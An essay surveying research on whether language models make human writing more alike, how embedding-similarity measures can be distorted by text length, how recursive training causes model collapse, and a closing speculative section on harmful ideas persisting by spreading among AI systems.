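Many people who write with a language model use it for only part of the work. They ask it for an idea, accept a suggested phrase or have it improve a draft. This help may make each piece better but the pieces as a group more alike, because so many writers get it from the same source.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser did much to establish the worry that language models make writing more alike with a 2024 experiment. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story set at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and the rest could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1 percent and for usefulness, roughly how publishable a story was, by 9.0 percent. The least creative writers gained the most. But stories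 by people who saw one AI idea were more alike than stories by people who worked alone, by 0.56 standard deviations.

The experiment can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of sharing a source of ideas. If one novelist had supplied all the ideas, the stories might have converged just as much.

Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike and used a narrower vocabulary, while GPT-3 caused no significant loss of variety. Most of the change came from the text InstructGPT contributed. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

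Convergence can also favor one culture over another. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people, about half in India and half in the United States, to write about subjects such as food and festivals. Some had an AI tool that suggested how to continue their text. It tended to propose pizza as a favorite food and Christmas as a favorite holiday. Indians accepted 25 percent of the suggestions and Americans 19 percent, and the Indians' writing moved toward American styles.

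Writing can become more uniform in one respect and more varied in another. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three instructions and used GPT-5 to score their structure. The variance in the essays' cohesion fell by 70 to 78 percent, but the range of perspectives grew. The effect also depended on the instructions, and specific ones made the essays more varied in depth of argument. No students took part in the rewriting, so the study shows what a model does to an essay when nobody rejects its changes.

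### What the usual measure does

Most studies of similarity use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, so that texts with similar meanings should end up in similar directions from the origin. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings *x* and *y* is

cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|)

It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To measure how alike *n* texts are, researchers average the cosine over all pairs of different texts:

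*H* = [1 / *n*(*n* − 1)] Σ cos(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), for all *i* ≠ *j*

*H* can be high even when the texts differ in content. The embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but all of the similarity comes from the first number. If every text in the collection has a 3 there, sharing it doesn't show that these two are especially alike. Real embedding models can have the same problem. With DeBERTa, pairs of random Reddit comments have an average cosine of 0.92.

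Embedding distance still captures something that people notice. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked 22 people whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. Embedding distance correlated with their majority verdicts at about 0.8. Models' ratings based on criteria suited to each task correlated more closely, at 0.90 to 0.94. The criteria vary because repeated requests for a riddle should produce different riddles, while a sum has only one correct answer.

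### When length looks like agreement

A study by Fengming Liu found that conservatives' comments on the Reddit forum r/AskConservatives became more alike after ChatGPT's release, while liberals' comments on a sister forum changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026) later showed, in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, that this result came mostly from the length of the comments.

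DeBERTa gives longer texts higher similarity scores. The conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, which made them seem increasingly varied. When the comments stopped shrinking, the apparent rise in variety ended too, and this looked like a turn toward uniformity.

Liu and Shu demonstrated the problem by cutting the same 20,000 comments to their first 10 words and then to their first 150. The mean cosine was 0.904 for the shorter versions and 0.968 for the longer ones, a difference eight times the size of the effect Liu had reported. They also replaced every comment in the study with a random one of about the same length, whatever its subject, date or author's politics. Length alone reproduced 81 percent of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals. When they compared only comments of similar length, no significant difference remained.

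Answers on two technical sites in the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange grew longer after ChatGPT's release, which falsely raised their measured similarity. Once Liu and Shu accounted for length, they found no sign that the sites had become more uniform.

Researchers commonly correct text embeddings by subtracting their average, which removes what all the texts share, and then rescaling the results to the same length. This can make the measurement worse. When Liu and Shu applied this correction to Doshi and Hauser's stories, the effect reversed, and the AI-assisted stories appeared more varied than the others by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

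The reason is that AI-assisted stories lie close to the average story, so rescaling makes small differences between them count as large ones. Similarly, if one person stands a few steps north of the center of a town square and another a few steps east, they are close together but in quite different directions from the center. Measuring each story's distance from the center of its group, without rescaling, brought back the original effect.

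Liu and Shu also rated how exposed 31 studies of similarity were to these problems.

| Type of study | Studies | At medium or higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compares groups at one time, using an embedding model built to compare texts or a company's embedding service | 14 | 0 |
| Compares periods, using the same kinds of model | 9 | 5 |
| Uses a general language model such as DeBERTa for embeddings | 5 | 4 |
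| Uses another or an unclear method | 3 | 1 |

The finding that AI ideas made stories more alike is safe, because it held with all three embedding models that Liu and Shu tried. The narrower vocabulary independently supports Padmakumar and He's result. The findings most at risk come from studies that compare one period with another, including those of online reviews, petitions and college admissions essays. *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a widely reported 2025 study of essay writing, is also at risk because essay length differed between its groups. A high rating means that length could have distorted a result, and only reanalyzing the data can show whether it did.

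### The artificial hivemind

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, chose 100 of them, and had each language model they tested answer every request 50 times. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a set of phone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

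The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers from 25 models seemed to form two groups, one calling time a river and the other calling it a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that the answers did not fall into two groups. They obtained 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, and sorted them by what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2 percent of them, weaving appeared in 3.3 percent, and many other comparisons appeared a few times each. Reducing the embeddings to two dimensions for the plot had hidden this variety.

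The models look little more imaginative after the correction. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5 percent used the river metaphor. The effective number of metaphors, calculated with the entropy formula used earlier for music genres, was 6.2, but some answers offered several metaphors. Among those that settled on one, it was 1.86, which is less variety than if the answers had been split evenly between two metaphors.

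Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline is more damaging. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible replies to one question will be more similar than that, because they share a subject and format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but some remains unexplained.

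Jiang and colleagues had also argued that developers would need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested an easier remedy, rewording the request. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the answers were much less alike by the embedding measures. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so rewording may not have produced more ideas.

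The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious. It describes "two visually prominent regions" on the plot, says that the unrelated answers are not a matched baseline, and presents training as one part of the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they "do not resolve whether the Artificial Hivemind is real." To settle the question, researchers would need to know how varied people's answers are. People have called time a river since ancient times, and they might do it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

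### Oak, hammer and rose

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool, a flower and so on, in one word. It counted exact matches, which is simpler than using embeddings, and it includes an older set of human answers for comparison. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the models' answers for trees, "hammer" 95 percent for tools and "rose" 92 percent for flowers. When the models were asked simply to pick a word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity".

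Parikh could compare the models' answers in 20 of the 96 categories with answers that psychologists had collected from American students around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For trees, only 31 percent of the students had named an oak first. One exception was countries, where 66 percent of the students named the United States and the models almost never did.

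The comparison isn't exact, because the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used only their first, while each model answered eight times. But giving each model a single vote did not reduce the contrast. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. This is good evidence that models converge more than people do when they name things, but it doesn't show that they do so when they write stories.

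Asking for originality has limited effects, and the census suggests this is because models often give the same unusual answers. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, they named more kinds of fruit than before, but 78 percent of their answers were durian or rambutan.

### Are new websites more alike?

Differences that tests find between models and people matter to culture only if they affect what people read. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in monthly samples of new English-language websites from August 2022 to May 2025. By May 2025, a detector classified roughly 35 percent of the new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Visokay and colleagues found a lower share because they also counted older pages.

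Dolezal and colleagues also asked American adults how they thought AI was changing the web, then checked whether each change was greater in months with more AI text.

| Belief | Americans who agreed | Correlation with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | 60.9% | 0.47 (*p* = 0.004) |
| Writing is becoming artificially cheerful | 72.0% | 0.56 (*p* = 0.0003) |
| Individual styles are giving way to a uniform voice | 83.0% | 0.24 (*p* = 0.17) |

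The belief that most people held is the one without significant support. Dolezal and colleagues also found no significant rise in factual errors.

Dolezal and colleagues measured the range of ideas by the average cosine similarity between pages, which was 0.0701 among AI sites and 0.0526 among the others. Values this low rule out the worst form of the length problem, in which unrelated texts already score 0.9. But even with the embedding model least affected by length in Liu and Shu's tests, scores varied by 0.026 when they cut the same comments to different lengths, which is more than the 0.018 gap between AI and other sites. Dolezal and colleagues used the longest paragraph on each page and dropped any under 100 words, which should reduce the risk, but AI paragraphs could still be longer than human ones. Replacing each paragraph with a random one of the same length, as Liu and Shu did with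 comments, would show how much of the gap is due to length.

AI text became more common over these months, so anything else that changed steadily would also correlate with it. A 33 percent gap in similarity between AI sites and others would make the whole web more uniform by a much smaller amount. Suppose 35 percent of sites are AI-made, and that they resemble human sites no more than human sites resemble one another. Only about one pair of sites in eight would consist of two AI sites, so the average similarity across the web would rise by about 4 percent.

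The result for style is also weaker than it sounds, because with 33 monthly samples a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. A modest move toward a uniform voice could have gone undetected. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that vocabulary is more varied within AI-generated documents than within human ones, by two standard deviations, yet the AI-generated documents share a recognizable style. Text that AI has only edited lacks this consistent style, which may be one reason samples that mix generated and edited text show no clear trend.

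### Where the sameness enters

After a model's initial training, developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then adjust it based on ratings. Most of the convergence appears before the ratings are used, even though raters might favor safe answers. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model that Parikh examined, 23 percent of answers matched the most common answer in the census after the initial training. That share rose to 54 percent after fine-tuning on examples and was 57 percent at the end of training.

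The fine-tuning examples don't seem to supply the models' favorite answers either. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a model on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model didn't pick up that comparison, and compared time to a river 48 percent of the time. It learned a food metaphor only when the examples included five to seven copies of it. Models without any fine-tuning produced varied metaphors when they completed a sentence. But when the text began with "Sure! Happy to help", one of these models chose a river 87 percent of the time and another chose a thief 85 percent of the time.

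The models' favorite words seem to come from the initial training on human writing, and fine-tuning makes the model choose them more consistently. That would explain why Padmakumar and He found a loss of variety with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. The models' favorite was the most frequent word among their answers in only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories, so repeating common words doesn't fully explain the pattern. Nobody has yet explained why the models favor "serendipity".

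Later training can still change a model a great deal. Parikh measured, in bits, how surprising each model's answers were compared with those of all the others. Each additional bit means the answers were half as likely. An early 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 model scored 1.61. A later version, V3.2, scored 3.23, although DeepSeek had not trained it from scratch. The company's next models scored between 1.8 and 1.9.

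Newer models' answers are not clearly more or less varied than those of older models. Scores fell from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google's Gemini models and xAI's Grok models also became more conventional. Anthropic's Claude models did too until Opus 4.5, which had the lowest score of all at 1.00, but several later ones gave less conventional answers. When Parikh compared models of similar size, the overall trend was no longer significant. Schaeffer and colleagues' more recent models had an average cosine similarity of 0.805 between answers to the same request, about the same as Jiang and colleagues had reported. Reasoning before answering, a feature of recent models, may reduce variety. Of 25 models that can answer with or without it, 22 gave more conventional answers when they reasoned.

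### One model instead of one formula

Adorno and Horkheimer expected sameness because a few firms avoided risk by repeating what had sold. A shared model can produce sameness without anyone choosing a formula. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe how this could happen. In their mathematical model, a writer's style settles at

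*a* = (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*

where *r* is the style the writer prefers, *q* is the language model's style, and λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. Suppose one writer likes to open 10 percent of sentences with "but", another 50 percent, and the model does so in 30 percent. If λ is 0.5, the writers end up at 20 and 40 percent, and the difference between them has halved.

Thejaswi and colleagues show that writers may conform more than is good for the group, because each gains from clear, conventional prose but ignores readers' enjoyment of a distinctive voice. This can happen without anyone wanting a uniform culture or any studio fearing a commercial failure. They also show that a language model that adapts to each writer can preserve differences between writers. Both results follow from their assumptions, and they did not test either on real writers.

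The two explanations also differ about competition. In Peterson and Berger's history of pop music, variety returned when small labels broke the large companies' hold on the market. Parikh's 105 models came from more than 20 developers, yet they still gave the same answer, oak. A person who consults three companies' chatbots may get much the same answer from each, so adding more companies may not increase variety. Adorno could reply that songwriters also copied one another's hits while the market was competitive, and AI developers may well train on similar data or on one another's output. But he thought songwriters copied hits because they sold, and no company earns more because its model outputs "oak".

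A shared model could also make private writing, such as wedding speeches and letters of condolence, more alike. The culture industry thesis gives no reason to expect this, because it concerns works made for sale. The experiments with stories and essays show that writing can become more alike while people are using a model. The evidence outside experiments is thinner. On Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people write for one another without pay, the apparent rise in uniformity disappeared once Liu and Shu accounted for length.

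## What happens when models learn from machine-made culture

AI-generated text makes up a growing share of the web pages that companies collect to train new models. Recursive training means training a model on data that includes the output of earlier models. It can cause model collapse, a loss of quality or variety that affects rare cases first. Some of this loss would occur even without a preference for common works, because a sample can miss a rare work by chance.

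### Why rare forms disappear first

Suppose that 1 percent of songs are sea shanties and that a simple model copies the proportions it finds in its training data.

1. The model trains on 100 songs.
2. It produces new songs in the same proportions.
3. The next model trains on 100 of those songs, and the process repeats.

The chance that a sample of 100 contains no shanty is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one can produce shanties. This can happen even though the process isn't biased against shanties. Samples with two or more offset those with none, so the average share across all possible samples stays at 1 percent.

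Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long forms take to disappear when each model learns from the previous one's output. By their formula, a form with one copy among 100 works has about an 84 percent chance of disappearing within ten rounds, while a form with ten copies has at most an 18 percent chance. The time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. A larger collection therefore protects a form only if its number of copies grows too. If a million songs include only one shanty, the next sample of a million still has a 37 percent chance of containing none.

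The range of qualities that vary by degree, such as tempo, also narrows. Suppose each model fits a bell curve to the tempos of 100 songs, then draws 100 new tempos from that curve for the next model to fit. The tempos in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the curve's true center, so their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is on average 1 percent too low. After 100 rounds, the average variance is again 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, of its starting value. A typical run ends lower, at about 13 percent, because a few runs with unusually wide curves raise the average.

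Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the average variance across runs constant. But Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero. The average stays constant only because a few runs, fewer each round, develop very large variances.

Population geneticists call this kind of change random drift. In their standard model, Wright–Fisher, each generation of genes is a random sample of the last, and rare genes can die out by chance even if they are no worse than common ones. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that recursive training is exactly this process when the language model records only how often each word occurs and each new training collection consists entirely of the model's output.

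Researchers have applied the idea to culture since the 1960s, when the archaeologist Lewis Binford proposed "cultural drift". *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes how Fraser Neiman later studied the decoration of pottery made in southern Illinois between 200 BC and AD 600. He compared the variety of designs with the variety that random copying alone would produce. A large difference would have suggested that people preferred some designs to others.

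### How the alarm began

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write continuations of passages from them. They then trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process for nine generations. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

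Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. It began at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of models without any of the original data. When they included a random 10 percent of the original data in each generation's training set, performance declined only slightly.

The later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Errors therefore accumulated as variety declined. Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of drawing at random, so rare text was not lost by chance alone.

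*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) helps separate chance from preference. It used the same model and Wikipedia collection for ten generations. Variety collapsed when each generation trained only on the model's most probable samples, but keeping a random half of the samples made no difference. A model trained only on its predecessors' output kept 59 percent of the original variety by the tenth generation, far more than the 33 percent that pure drift predicted. The paper's explanation is that the model could still draw on what it had learned before the experiment.

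### Adding data instead of replacing them

In Shumailov and colleagues' harshest test, each generation's output replaced all the earlier training data. On the web, though, old pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the effects of replacing old data and keeping it alongside the new. The study trained language models of up to 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on simple children's stories. Models got worse every round when new stories replaced the old ones, eventually writing phrases such as "Grandma's possibilitant", but stayed as good as before or improved when the new stories were added to the old.

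A simplified mathematical model explains the difference. If each generation replaces the data, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and the error grows only as

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

After ten rounds the total is about 1.55 times the first error, and it can never exceed 1.65 times.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models on photographs of faces. Accumulating data greatly slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still included men and women, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The average error can therefore stay moderate while less common details disappear, and that loss matters most for culture.

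Whether a model has "collapsed" often depends on the definition. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers and finds eight definitions, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit and the disappearance of rare cases. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the leveling off showed that collapse had been avoided.

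Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also estimated how long drift would take to reduce everything to a single form. The expected number of model generations is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, which comes to trillions for the public text now available. They therefore dismiss total collapse as a present threat, but they do expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how fast. Both conclusions follow from the shanty example, in which a form with one copy can vanish in the first round while the collection as a whole changes imperceptibly.

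### What companies keep and throw away

Companies publish little about the training data for their newest models, so the clearest evidence comes from older and more open projects. Many developers deliberately use synthetic data, meaning text written by models. Microsoft reported that synthetic text made up about 40 percent of the training mix for Phi-4, a model released in December 2024, and web pages rewritten by AI another 15 percent. Developers choose such text for its quality, so it differs from a random scrape of AI pages.

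*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixing human text into the training data as the standard safeguard. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out that the leading companies already hold copies of the web from before AI text became common. Researchers still disagree about how much human text a model needs, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that it is more than earlier work implied. Developers also struggle to tell which recent text was written by humans. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a detection method, notes that the studies of collapse it reviews offer no way to judge an unlabeled collection.

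Filtering can remove bad text, but it can also narrow what remains. In 2024 the company Hugging Face had a Llama model grade about 450,000 web pages for educational value, trained a filter on those grades, and used it to discard 92 percent of a large web collection. Models trained on the remaining pages did better on tests of knowledge. Those tests would not measure whether the models had lost jokes, dialects or unusual styles of argument.

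Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, show how a filter can undo the benefit of accumulating data. A hospital might add artificial patient records to its own but keep only the ones that resemble patients it has already treated. If few of those patients were children, the filter will reject many realistic records of children. Qiao and colleagues prove that when a filter always favors data near the same target, variety shrinks toward zero even if all earlier data is kept.

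The decline follows a power law, with the variance after *t* rounds roughly proportional to *t*^(−ψ), where ψ depends on the filter. If ψ is 0.5, the variance falls to about a tenth of its starting value by round 100 but takes until round 10,000 to reach a hundredth, so most of the loss comes early. The proof assumes that the data follow a bell curve and the target never moves, while real developers change their filters often. Qiao and colleagues found that institutions could reduce the loss by combining information about their data into a broader standard, without sharing the records.

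Their mathematics also applies when a company generates several answers and keeps the one people like best. The filter then represents popular taste, and what people rate second best gradually disappears from the training data.

### Why small languages are more exposed

A million AI-written pages would hardly change the mix of English text online but could exceed everything people have written in a small language. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that model collapse therefore threatens "low-resource" communities most. They use the term for groups with little text online and for groups without the money or computing power to collect data and train models.

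Jarvis and colleagues also argue that filters may mistake authentic but unusual language for poor writing, including slurs that their targets have reclaimed. Models rely on patterns learned from larger languages to handle small ones, so further training may erode the small ones faster. They cite an estimate that paying people to write a model's training data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. This expense pushes poorer communities toward the synthetic text that could harm them.

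*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* is a position paper and doesn't measure the decline of any particular language over generations of models. The first step of such a decline has happened on Wikipedia, however. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic edition, had found that people who didn't speak the language had written nearly all its articles. Many had used machine translation, which produced nonsensical sentences. Wehr asked for the edition to be closed. Wikipedia is an important source of training text for small languages, so later translation programs can learn these mistakes from it.

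In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained an image generator on pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, adding random distortion to some of its output. After six rounds, software still identified more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. A model could likewise keep producing plenty of text that software labels Greenlandic while losing the idioms Greenlandic speakers use most naturally, so counting pages would be a poor way to detect the loss.

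### The social loop

AI text can also change culture without anyone retraining a model. A person reads an AI-written report and publishes something that reuses a phrase from it, and somebody else learns the phrase from that person. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) distinguish this social loop from the training loop and call the social loop "upstream" because it determines what future training data contain. They cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often have spread into podcasts, which is evidence that the loop reaches unscripted speech.

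The two loops can also reinforce each other. Conde, Cheung and colleagues give the example of Spanish in *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An earlier study found that most openly available models had not learned a significant fraction of Spanish words. If people read more text from such models, they will see those words less often and perhaps use them less, which leaves fewer examples for training the next model.

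People have a choice at every step of the social loop. Podcasters used "delve" less after it became notorious, whereas a model trained only to copy its data would not avoid a word for that reason. The main safeguard against model collapse is to keep training on older human writing, such as a company's copy of the web from 2020. This doesn't protect people, because someone learning to write a letter of condolence will mostly read the letters that people send now, and few will look up older ones to keep their style varied.

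### Pictures passed back and forth

Models can also respond to one another's works without retraining or people in between. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a prompt and another describe the picture, then used the description as the next prompt. One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious, empty-looking red room.

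Hintze and colleagues ran 700 such chains for 100 rounds each, starting from deliberately varied prompts and using seven settings for the randomness of the descriptions. The chains ended with similar images, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial rooms and cities at night. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music". They counted 12 motifs when they grouped the final descriptions from all 700 chains together, but roughly 14 to 20 when they grouped each setting separately. Combining the chains can't remove motifs that were already there, so the count of 12 depends partly on the grouping method.

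Other pairs of models also produced generic scenes. The choice of describing model affected how much a chain changed from step to step far more than the choice of image generator did. Hintze attributes much of the convergence to what people photograph, and told Scimex that it came largely from "a bias in the dataset" (*Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*). In chains of up to 1,000 rounds, a stable motif sometimes gave way to a different generic one after several hundred rounds.

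Conde and colleagues had found drift without convergence. They ran 60 photographs through GPT-4o and the image generator DALL-E 3 for 40 generations. A photograph of a child holding a frisbee on a beach became a circle of robed figures under a cosmic mandala, but the chains as a whole didn't settle on anything specific. The chains were shorter than Hintze and colleagues' and used different models, and either the length or the models could explain the different results. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that when an unchanged model repeatedly rewrites text, the variety of sentences can increase.

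People also distort works when they pass them along. Albrecht Dürer based his 1515 woodcut of a rhinoceros on a written description and a sketch, and artists copied its mistakes for more than a century. Experiments since the 1930s have found that stories and drawings passed from person to person drift toward what people already expect. Hintze and colleagues think variety falls further in the AI loops than in human chains, but they didn't give people the same task, so the size of the difference is unknown.

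The loops would be more damaging if the models also learned from the results. In *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*, Gao and Li (2025) prove for simplified models that a text model and an image model trained on each other's output lose variety faster than when only one of them changes. Adding outside texts and images stops this loss.

### Adorno's circle and loss by sampling

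Adorno thought the culture industry shaped the tastes it claimed to serve. Recursive training is circular in a similar way, since each model helps produce the data that the next one is trained to match. But chance sampling can affect what models learn even if no one manipulates an audience or profits from the result, so the two accounts lead to different expectations.

| | Adorno's circle | Loss by sampling |
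|---|---|---|
| What protects a form | It fits the formula and sells | Many copies of it exist |
| Which rare forms disappear | Those that break the formula | Any of them, by luck |
| Several separate histories from one starting point | Much the same forms survive | Different rare forms survive |
| What would help | Shelter from the market | Larger samples and archives of older works |

The culture industry thesis therefore did not predict that rare forms would be lost through sampling, with nobody intending the loss or gaining from it. The mechanism is older than language models, as Neiman's study of pottery shows. Drift also adds to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because it needs neither a change in selection nor an increase in speed.

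Little evidence so far suggests that drift has removed anything from human culture. Most experiments suggest that preference does more damage than chance. Hintze and colleagues' chains started from very different points but ended with the same lighthouses, which points to a shared bias, because chance alone would have led them to different results. Keeping only the most likely text did far more harm than discarding half at random.

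Filtering by preference is closer to what Adorno described than sampling is. A filter that discards 92 percent of a web collection enforces a standard, as the agencies that refused unconventional songs did, but it covers far more works than any agency could read. This part of the AI claim therefore extends Adorno's to a larger scale. To measure how much chance contributes, researchers could train ten separate lines of models from one collection, with the same filter, and compare which rare words each line loses. Chance would explain the words that only some lines lose, and losses common to every line would point to the filter or the model's own bias.

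## Whether ideas can spread and survive without people

Chance can remove a rare form from culture even if nobody dislikes it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the reverse, that an idea could persist even though it ruins people. The older critics had no reason to consider this, because hit songs, television news and social media posts all needed a living audience. A book can store an idea for centuries without a single believer, but an AI system may also be able to copy itself and argue with doubters, which a book can't do.

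### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in what is now South Africa, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the promise easier to believe. According to Kulveit's essay *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, about 40,000 people starved, and the survivors had to ask the colonizers for help. Kulveit argues that nobody believes the prophecy today because it destroyed the community that believed it.

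The essay compares this to a trade-off in the spread of disease. A virus that kills too many of its hosts too quickly, as Ebola does, has little time to spread. By the same reasoning, the worst of the ideologies that last tend to harm outsiders and spare their believers.

This limit doesn't apply when a disease lives mainly in another species. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops it and rarely passes from person to person, but it persists because it circulates among dogs and other animals. Kulveit fears that AI systems could play the same role for ideas. If an idea spread mainly among AI systems, its success would no longer depend on whether people survived it.

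The Xhosa case illustrates the limit less clearly than Kulveit suggests. Most Xhosa survived, and they had another reason to stop believing when the last promised day passed in February 1857 and no ancestors came. People can drop an idea when it fails, or when they see what it does to others, long before it kills everyone who holds it. AI systems might also learn from such failures, so ideas that no longer needed human hosts could face other limits.

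### A model with two kinds of host

A simple model shows what AI hosts would change. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from Kulveit's essay. Let *v* be the harm an idea does to the people who hold it, and let *R* be the average number of new people to whom each of them passes it:

*R*(*v*) = √*v* / (0.1 + *v*)

The top of the fraction is how fast the idea spreads. It rises with *v* because the more time and money an idea takes from its believers, the more can go into winning converts. The bottom is the rate at which the idea loses believers, who either lose interest (0.1) or come to ruin (*v*). An idea spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

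Now suppose half of all new copies go to AI systems, each of which passes the idea on 1.6 times regardless of how much the idea harms people. The overall rate is then the average of the rates for people and AI systems.

| Harm, *v* | People only | Half AI | Half AI, and harm helps the idea spread among AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.14 | 1.64 |

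When all hosts are people, any idea with a *v* above about 0.79 dies out. When half the hosts are AIs, the limit rises to about 6. There is no limit once AIs make up 62.5 percent of hosts, because they then keep the idea going by themselves (0.625 × 1.6 = 1). AI hosts allow very harmful ideas to survive but give them no advantage over mild ones, since the most successful idea still has a *v* of 0.1.

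In the last column, each unit of harm adds 0.5 to the AI rate, and the idea with a *v* of 2 does best. This could happen if an idea led believers to spend their savings on computers that repeat it. Kulveit thinks this kind of parasite is more likely than a belief that leads people straight to self-destruction. An idea that changed only in small steps would still stay near the mild end, because moderately harmful versions do worse than either extreme.

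### Indifference and hostility

Readers of the essay raised much the same issue. One asked another commenter why culture that didn't need human brains would become as bad for people as possible rather than "merely indifferent". The model supports this objection unless harming people helps an idea spread among AIs.

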